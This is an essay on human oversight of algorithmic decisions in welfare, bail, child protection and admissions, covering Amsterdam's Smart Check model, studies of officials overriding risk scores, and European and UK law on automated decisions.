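If people must make the moral choices, we still need to decide which people. Amsterdam faced this question when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and by the city's figures, more than half of investigations into applications found nothing wrong. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of real errors.

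Amsterdam had the childcare benefits affair in mind and took unusual care with its welfare model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, leaving out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that lets people trace what caused a score, and it gave journalists the code.

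Officials then had to choose a fairness criterion. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on several such criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
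| False positive rate | Share of people needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that every group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on efficiency.

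Equalizing the false positive share is a reasonable aim, but it can leave people who need no investigation more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who need no investigation. The table implies that this proportion was about 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 14 percent, it would still have flagged 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 35 percent of the non-Dutch ones. The burden is equal when averaged over everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need checking. An applicant who needs no investigation might well prefer the criterion that compares her with other applicants who need none.

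The team reduced the bias by changing the weight of people of Western and non-Western nationality in the training data. In tests, this nearly removed the gap by the city's criterion. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared relatively worse.

The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to the City of Amsterdam's register entry, an enforcement employee checked each result. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged about 15 percent of applicants and half of them were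 women, the gap between the sexes would be about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 2. The failure to reduce investigations is harder to excuse, though Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have fixed it.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the trial. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

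### Who should have chosen?

Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop the experiment. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and they used fewer variables and dropped age because of its comments. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

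The city went ahead. A page on openresearch.amsterdam, a site about the city's research, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because the city let recipients comment on how to build the model but not decide whether to build it. Elected councillors had little more influence. They learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said that officials were informing them rather than asking them to vote.

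Officials and data scientists therefore made most of the normative choices, including the fairness criterion and which disparities between groups to correct. They knew the most about what the model could do, but they had no particular authority to decide that unequal treatment by nationality mattered more than unequal treatment of parents. A vote by the elected council would have given that decision a mandate. But welfare recipients are a minority in any city, and the majority may accept checks that they will never undergo.

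Frontline staff know the applicants best, but when the city tested its existing process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city went back to that process when the trial stopped. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said this was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so.

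The people affected by a system bear its harm and often see it first. The main difficulty with giving them a veto is that blocking a new system leaves the old one in place, and the old one may be worse. The recipients on the council also could not speak for taxpayers, or for future applicants who might have gained from a better model. But besides objecting to bias, they also doubted that the city should be searching so hard for fraud, and wanted it to address rising living costs and its distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

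Work on the fairness criterion could not have answered that question, which was one for elected politicians. A reasonable arrangement would have had them vote on the system's purpose before anyone built it, knowing the Participation Council's objections, and then vote on the criterion once the engineers could show what each option implied. Amsterdam also did not control all of the choice. A city spokesperson said that national law obliges municipalities to punish mistakes, so even a perfect model would have contributed to penalties that the city did not set.

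### What people choose when asked

Most people say they want a human involved. In one large survey, 73 percent of Germans opposed letting algorithms make decisions without a human check. But survey respondents have nothing at stake, so economists have also run experiments with real money.

In a laboratory experiment in early 2020, most of the students were "workers", who spent eight minutes moving sliders on a screen. The computer paired the workers, doubled the earnings of one partner, chosen at random, and pooled both partners' money. Other students, the "deciders", had each proposed one of six rules for dividing the money, such as equal shares or payment by results, and the computer had drawn one proposal. Before starting work, and without knowing which rule had been drawn, each worker could pay 10 cents to choose whether a program or a person would apply it. The program had to follow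 the rule, while the person could switch to another after seeing how the pair had done.

Of the 60 workers, 55 percent paid for the person, 18 percent paid for the program, and 27 percent paid for neither. The workers might have wanted a human, or they might have wanted someone who could make an exception. A second experiment tested these explanations. The person could still change the rule, but only by giving up their whole €10 fee, so in practice they were almost as bound as the program. Among 58 new workers, 14 percent paid for the person, 19 percent for the program, and 67 percent for neither, so the workers in the first experiment had apparently been paying for discretion.

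They got little for their money, since only 4 of the 20 deciders who were free to change the rule did so, and all 4 went back to the one they had originally proposed. That looks more like attachment to their own idea of fairness than mercy towards an unlucky worker. The experiments also never offered a program that could depart from the rule. A language model might now be able to do this, and if discretion is what people value, some of them might choose it.

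The University of Portsmouth (2024) reports the opposite preference in a study published in *Public Choice*. More than 200 people in Britain and Germany performed tasks for money, then voted on whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the earnings between pairs of them. Over 60 percent chose the algorithm, whether or not discrimination was possible. The students could choose neither, but that does not explain the difference, because 33 of the 44 who expressed a preference chose the person.

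The more important difference is probably what the participants were choosing. In the student experiment, a rule already existed and the question was whether anyone could depart from it. In the Portsmouth study, a person or an algorithm had to decide how to divide the money, and a person might do that on a whim. People can want an official to be able to soften a known rule and still distrust an official who has no rule. The Portsmouth participants' views also changed after they saw the results. They found the algorithm's decisions less satisfying and less fair than people's, and they reacted worst to divisions that matched no recognised principle of fairness.

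Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people to rate the fairness of a decision procedure. Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied to policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees: a person decided alone, a person used a computer's prediction as extra information, a person mostly followed the computer, or the computer decided alone. Participants gave the highest ratings when a person used the prediction as extra information and the lowest when the computer decided alone. They rated a person deciding alone about as fair as a person mostly following the computer.

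Participants did not know how any case turned out and had no money at stake. Their ratings may therefore reflect what sounds fair more than what they would want for themselves. They preferred the second procedure partly because they thought it was more accurate, a factual belief that could be wrong.

### Why preference is not justification

A benefits office could use the vignette results cynically, by having an official approve nearly all of its model's recommendations. The procedure could then seem as fair as a fully human one, and applicants would feel better treated even though the official's review gave them no extra protection.

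Preferences also depend on who the human is. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the city's officers were Black. A majority that trusts the police might vote for officers, but its preference would be a poor justification to a driver with good reason to fear them. Sometimes a popular choice also leads to worse results. Huq notes that Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective model for locating defective water pipes and returned to human decision-makers, who found far fewer of the pipes.

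There is still a case for taking preferences seriously. Research on policing and courts has linked perceived fairness to people's willingness to obey the law, and citizens may choose a slower or less accurate procedure for themselves if they understand what they are giving up. But a right based only on preference would end if the preference changed. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq, suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

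## Do people decide better when they can overrule an algorithm?

People may want an official who can make exceptions and still fare worse under one. Two judges can reach opposite decisions on the same file, and one judge can decide the same case differently in the morning and the afternoon. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments that should agree. Bias, by contrast, is error that leans consistently in one direction.

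Suppose that 20 percent of defendants of a certain type will miss court or commit a crime before trial, and that five judges estimate the risk at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent. Their average is right, so they are unbiased, but their average squared error is 50. If all five had said 27 percent, they would have a bias of 7 points but no disagreement, or noise, and their average squared error would be 49. The two groups are about equally inaccurate, but with the first, a defendant's freedom also depends on which judge hears the case.

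A fixed algorithm has no noise of this kind, though it may well be biased. Letting officials overrule it brings back some of the noise but also lets them use whatever they know that the algorithm leaves out. Several groups of researchers have studied whether decisions improve as a result.

### Bail judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with separate risk scores for missing court and for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could overrule the recommendation, and they detained 12 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those whom it recommended detaining.

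These rates do not show who was right, because a judge might agree with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest but want to release more of them. That is a difference in values rather than skill. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened had the court released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The defendants the judge released would have the same misconduct rate as those the algorithm would release if the judge was only more lenient, and a lower rate if the judge was better at spotting risk.

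The comparison lacks some data because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so misconduct among the people they released must be close to the rate for everyone below that score. For each score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. The results depend on that extrapolation, but other ways of extrapolating gave similar answers.

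On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

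Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again. If the court had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 percent. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, so the estimated rate for the people they jailed would have been only about 9 percent. There is little sign that the judges jailed the more dangerous defendants, though the standard error of around 6 points is too large to conclude that they jailed the safer ones.

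### What set the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10 percent, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts in the score similarly. Experience, gender, race and political party did not predict a judge's group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better one.

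The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more lenient towards defendants whose reports contained warnings, such as a threat to a victim, although these warnings did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered drug treatment or supervision. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones gave more importance to race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

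The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Noise and bias were linked here, because a random event in a judge's week brought out a racial difference in treatment.

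A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted results in the second half, so a court with enough records could learn whose overrides tend to help. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every judge. They also suggest adding the useful private information to the algorithm, which would reduce the better judges' advantage. A system able to read the whole report might reduce it further.

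### Child welfare workers who caught the mistakes

Overrides look better in studies of child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk of events such as the child's removal from home. At the highest levels of risk, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated.

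After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some facts about families, so hotline workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined the workers' decisions when the two versions differed. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, hotline workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers then offered services to more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15 percent in the second. This is some evidence that the hotline workers had noticed real problems, although officials also decide who is offered services.

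They were less good at catching false alarms. When the screen showed a flag that they needed a supervisor's approval to ignore, they investigated 66 percent of the families. When the flag was a mistake, they still investigated 57 percent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call, could look up the correct history in the county's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may lack that last advantage. The bail judges had much less information. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They also had to improve on a working score, while the hotline workers had to improve on a faulty one. If technical faults are common or serious enough, an agency could reasonably keep people in the process to guard against them, even if their overrides make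 a working system slightly worse.

A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues looked at race in the same county. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), its main result was that following the algorithm alone would have left a gap of 20 percent between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, and the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9 percent. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as workers overriding erroneous decisions. Some of those decisions probably were erroneous, but a smaller gap does not prove that each change was right. Workers can also narrow a gap by missing Black children who are in danger, or by sending investigators to white families who do not need them.

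*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores. This does not contradict Cheng's result, because the experiment compared workers who had a tool with workers who did not, while Cheng compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone. The combination could be fairer than either the people or the algorithm separately.

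### Parole officers in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines overrides by parole officers in Georgia. An algorithm scores each parolee's risk from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision, but the officer may choose a different level. The researchers focused on 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

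Stricter overrides reduced new arrests over three years, and lighter ones had no significant effect. Assamidanov and Powell, who works for the state's supervision agency, take this as support for officers' judgment. The result can help an agency decide where to spend its money, but it is weaker evidence of officers' skill. If closer supervision prevents crime among parolees in general, an officer who chose people for it at random would also get good results. To show skill, the researchers would need to compare the officers' choices with an equal number of stricter overrides chosen in some other way, as Angelova and colleagues did by holding the release rate fixed. Arrest counts also leave out the burden of stricter supervision on parolees, who may face curfews and more frequent reporting.

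### When officials go along with the machine

An official who always accepts an algorithm's recommendations doesn't change its decisions, for better or worse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a London trial of live facial recognition in which police officers believed the system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Some people have the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, and stop using a good system after seeing it make a mistake.

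Kentucky provides unusually clear evidence of how a recommendation affects judges. From March 2011, a points system rated defendants there as low, moderate or high risk, and judges could see the rating. In June the legislature passed a law recommending that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The law added this advice without changing how the system calculated risk. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), 90 percent of defendants fell into those two groups, yet judges had been releasing only 32 percent of them without money bail.

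A score of 13 points meant moderate risk and 14 meant high risk, and defendants without a verified means of support received one extra point. Two defendants could therefore differ only in whether an official had confirmed their income, yet only one would receive a favourable recommendation.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions on either side of the boundary before and after the law. The law also told judges to take the ratings into account, so part of the change might have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the ratings by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. They had apparently been using them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright found that the recommendation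 increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the upper boundary. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though any judge could already see that they were low risk.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Judges who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to be harsh. After June 2011, a judge who released someone could point to the legislature.

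Going from a risk rating to "no money bail" requires a value judgment, and in Kentucky elected lawmakers had made it. Judges who followed the recommendation may have been accepting the lawmakers' authority to make that judgment, so not all of this should be counted as automation bias. The same effect would be more worrying if a vendor had written the recommendation, and the judges might have followed that too. Kentucky judges also overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, according to an earlier paper by Albright that Lee and colleagues report.

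A score can influence people even without a recommendation. Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments in which people made simulated decisions using a risk assessment. The advice could make their predictions more accurate, but they were usually wrong about when to depart from it, and race affected how they used it. In a later experiment, seeing a risk assessment led participants to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A court might introduce a tool only to estimate the probability that a defendant will offend, and find that it also changes how judges weigh liberty against safety. A judge who used to require a 30 percent risk before detaining someone might now detain at 25 percent, without having heard any argument for the change.

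### An experiment in college admissions

Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different years of data and randomly chose which model's score to display for each of 19,545 applicants. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of the applicants, so how favourable a score the officers saw depended partly on chance.

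Being lucky enough to have officers see the higher score seemed to make little difference to an applicant's chances. Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one, a gap that chance could easily explain. But so few people got in that this test could have missed an effect that mattered to applicants. The results are consistent with an increase of about one percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

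The experiment also cannot show why the officers' decisions were so steady. They may have ignored the scores, or used them while discounting small differences. Unlike the Kentucky judges, they had no recommendation or cutoff, and they had essays and references to read. Lee and colleagues mention a randomised trial of the PSA, the bail tool used in several states, which similarly found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. Officials probably resist a bare score more easily than one that comes with advice and protection from blame.

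### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A rule that a person must have the final say may protect nobody if officials sometimes override badly and sometimes defer. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of public algorithms. He argues that they assume people can perform this oversight, though most studies suggest they cannot. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. Explanations do not reliably help, since they can lead people to trust a system even when it is wrong.

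Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules legitimise systems that agencies should not use. Officials and vendors can praise an algorithm as more objective than people, then answer criticism by saying that a person makes the decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the department's leaders and the vendors responsible because they put the system into use.

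Green sees a frequent need for overrides as a symptom of a bad system. He argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only if officials regularly correct it, they should improve it or stop using it. He still wants people involved, and he proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it.

The agency would first write a public report. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the others, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Green's guide to the answer looks like this:

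| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as rigorous research supports it | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as rigorous research supports it |

The report would also need evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the system without approval. In Amsterdam, this would have given benefit recipients a formal way to raise their objections before the trial of the welfare model began.

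The proposal deals well with blame, because it makes the people who choose a system answer for it. It is less convincing about what should happen when an algorithm is rejected. Under Green's table, people make any decision that needs much discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy, but the people may be untrustworthy too. The bail judges who did worse than chance would fail every test that Green sets for algorithms. He replies that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, since an agency can reform its work in other ways. But Amsterdam went back to caseworkers its own tests had found biased. A fairer version of the rule would require the same report on the existing process, including its error rates and the variation between officials, and let the public compare the two.

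Green also gives only a sentence to the hotline workers in Allegheny County. Their record suggests that agencies can sometimes create the conditions that seem to have helped these workers. But most of the laws he criticises do not require those conditions, so the record does not answer his criticism.

### Would mercy count as a mistake?

Angelova and colleagues scored the judges' decisions by whether released defendants missed court or were arrested. A judge might release a woman with a 30 percent risk because she is the only carer of a disabled child, and detain a man with a 20 percent risk. On that scoring, the judge's choice is worse than the algorithm's, even if everyone in the courtroom agrees with it, because the score leaves out the effect on the child.

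The researchers acknowledge this limit. Their method suits decisions with one permitted, measurable aim, and bail law in the city they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge there who released the carer out of mercy would exceed her authority. The method would not suit sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. Lee and colleagues describe research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on risk scores for sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, so a model gives them higher risk scores, but many people also think that youth makes an offender less to blame. A study that counted only new crimes would record that leniency as error.

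De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the hotline's score covers only one of the things workers must consider, so a worker can trust the score completely and still decide against it.

The published figures allow a rough check of whether mercy could explain the bail judges' poor results. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released about 9 against the algorithm's advice and detained about 10 against it. The extra misconduct came to about 2 missed hearings or arrests per 100 defendants, or roughly one for every five people the judges released in place of someone the algorithm would have released.

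Someone might accept that tradeoff for the sake of carers and children. Mercy may explain some of the releases, but it cannot explain the overrides that put people in jail, which were about half of the total. The researchers also tested whether other aims might account for the results by counting only violent crimes, weighting offences by harm, and separating defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges who beat it on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the others were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

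### How to test a value judgment

An agency that wants to allow normative overrides needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones, and it cannot judge them only by the outcome the algorithm predicts. The agency can start by asking officials to record their reasons before anyone knows how the case turns out. A missing fact is the easiest to check of the three grounds for an override. If a judge releases people because they have found work, the court can later check whether defendants with new jobs did better than their scores predicted.

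When an agency overrides a rule because the rule defeats its own purpose or the result is unacceptable, it can still work out how much harm the override does. Suppose a court releases 50 carers a year whom its threshold would have jailed, and 12 of them miss court or get arrested. The court then knows roughly how much harm its policy towards carers does, and can ask whether it would defend that harm in public. Judges who see the figure can't assume their leniency is harmless, and a legislature that disagrees with the policy can change the law. The court should also count what the leniency achieved, such as how many children stayed out of foster care.

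Officials' consistency can be tested even when nobody agrees on the right answer, because noise is measured by how much they disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues applied the same principle in their experiment, which tested only whether an arbitrary difference in the score changed the decision. An agency could give 40 officials the same invented files, except that half would read that the defendant is a carer. If 70 percent of that half choose release, compared with 40 percent of the others, caring responsibilities are affecting decisions, as the officials say they should. The agency could then change only the defendant's race. A change in the release rate would be evidence of bias, whatever reasons the officials gave. If some officials release every carer and others release none, they disagree about values, and their managers or the legislature should settle the disagreement.

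Agencies could also ask a panel to review a sample of overrides without knowing what happened afterwards. People tend to judge a decision by its result, so a merciful release can look reckless if the defendant later commits a crime. The panel could review decisions that followed the algorithm too, since a sample of overrides would miss cases where an official should have shown mercy but didn't.

None of these tests produces a score as clear as a misconduct rate, and a panel can share the prejudices of the officials it reviews. But without some test, an official could excuse any decision as a value judgment, even one that came from a careless reading of the file, a dislike of people without telephones, or a bad mood. Even sincere value judgments depend on facts. A judge who releases a carer for her child's sake has made a factual mistake if the child lives with somebody else.

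Values also have to apply to more than one case. A judge who believes that carers deserve leniency should be lenient to the next carer, including one she finds less sympathetic. The judges who jailed more people after hearing about a stranger's crime returned to their usual decisions within a few shifts, so their temporary harshness probably didn't reflect a principle about liberty.

Officials who say they are making a moral judgment should be able to name the value at stake, show that it applies to the facts, treat similar cases alike and accept what is lost by favoring it. When an official records no reason for an override, the agency should treat the override as a prediction that the algorithm was wrong and score it like any other prediction.

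## What does the law require of human review?

Laws on automated decisions mostly require what lawyers call *meaningful human involvement*, which is review by a person who has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. They rarely require officials to name the value behind an override or show that it fits the facts. The European Union, the United Kingdom and California all have rules based on meaningful human involvement, but the rules differ on when a person must step in.

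### The European ban on fully automated decisions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data in the EU since 2018. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit is a legal effect, and an automatic refusal of credit usually counts as similarly significant.

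An organisation may fully automate a decision under three exceptions: if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes EU guidelines under which organisations cannot escape the ban in Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Paying a clerk to click "approve" would not be enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

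In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note, provided that the lender draws strongly on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold lenders scores predicting whether people would repay. When an applicant whom a lender had turned down asked how the score worked, SCHUFA withheld the details and said that lenders made the decisions. Without the ruling, the lender would have had to explain a score it did not understand, and SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation.

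Under the ruling, Article 22 may still apply to a decision that a bank employee has signed off on. But the Court did not say how heavily the bank must rely on the score. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. It is harder to say whether Article 22 should apply if a bank refuses 70 percent of low scorers and lends to the rest after properly reviewing their finances.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what organisations must tell people. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data had been used to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information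 to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

Such an explanation is most useful to someone whose record contains a mistake. For example, a customer who learns that an old, wrongly recorded debt decided the outcome can have it corrected. If the record is accurate, the customer learns where the threshold lies but gets no legal ground for arguing that it is too strict.

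### The fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR penalty yet. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

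Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. The Dutch regulator found that the software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that nobody at Uber had intervened in these decisions and that they affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver could not earn money through the platform. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

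Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that Uber said its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies included human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out fraud suspensions and other years, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. The regulator says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

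The regulator found no human involvement at all, so it did not have to decide how much would have been enough. The case also did not depend on whether the software was right about the drivers. Article 22 entitled drivers to a human decision even if they had cheated passengers, but it would not have given them grounds for complaint if a careful manager had wrongly suspended them.

### How Britain reversed the starting point

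The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in that copy. They generally allow fully automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and bars full automation when an organisation relies on one specific legal basis for using personal data. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of case count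 as having meaningful human involvement.

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that human review determines whether a decision is solely automated and is also something organisations must provide to comply with the law. Suppose one council lets software refuse housing support, while another has an official properly review each refusal. Only applicants to the first council get the four safeguards in Article 22C. The second council's decisions are not solely automated, even if the official nearly always agrees with the software, so its applicants must rely on whatever appeals and general data rights they have.

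Some harsh decisions may fall outside the provisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a system that applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop till that rejects certain payment cards, may not be making a decision of its own. By that reasoning, the provisions might not cover a program that reclaimed a whole childcare allowance whenever a parent could not prove every cost, since legislators chose the rule. The point is arguable, because the guidance also lists the calculation of tax bills among decisions with legal effects. Still, the provisions may not cover the people who most need mercy, if the rule applied to them is so simple that no algorithm has to evaluate them.

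### What makes involvement meaningful?

The ICO expects a reviewer to understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases will never be checked. Human involvement in designing the system is not enough either. In its guidance on recruitment, the ICO says reviewers must consider every candidate, not only the highest scorers. If an employer reads only the top 50 applications, the software alone has rejected everyone else.

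Independence is harder to establish. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the mere presence of a person is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. A regulator cannot use reviewers' rate of agreement with the system to tell whether they meet this standard. If software is right in 98 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer will accept 98 of its recommendations, and someone who approves everything will accept all 100.

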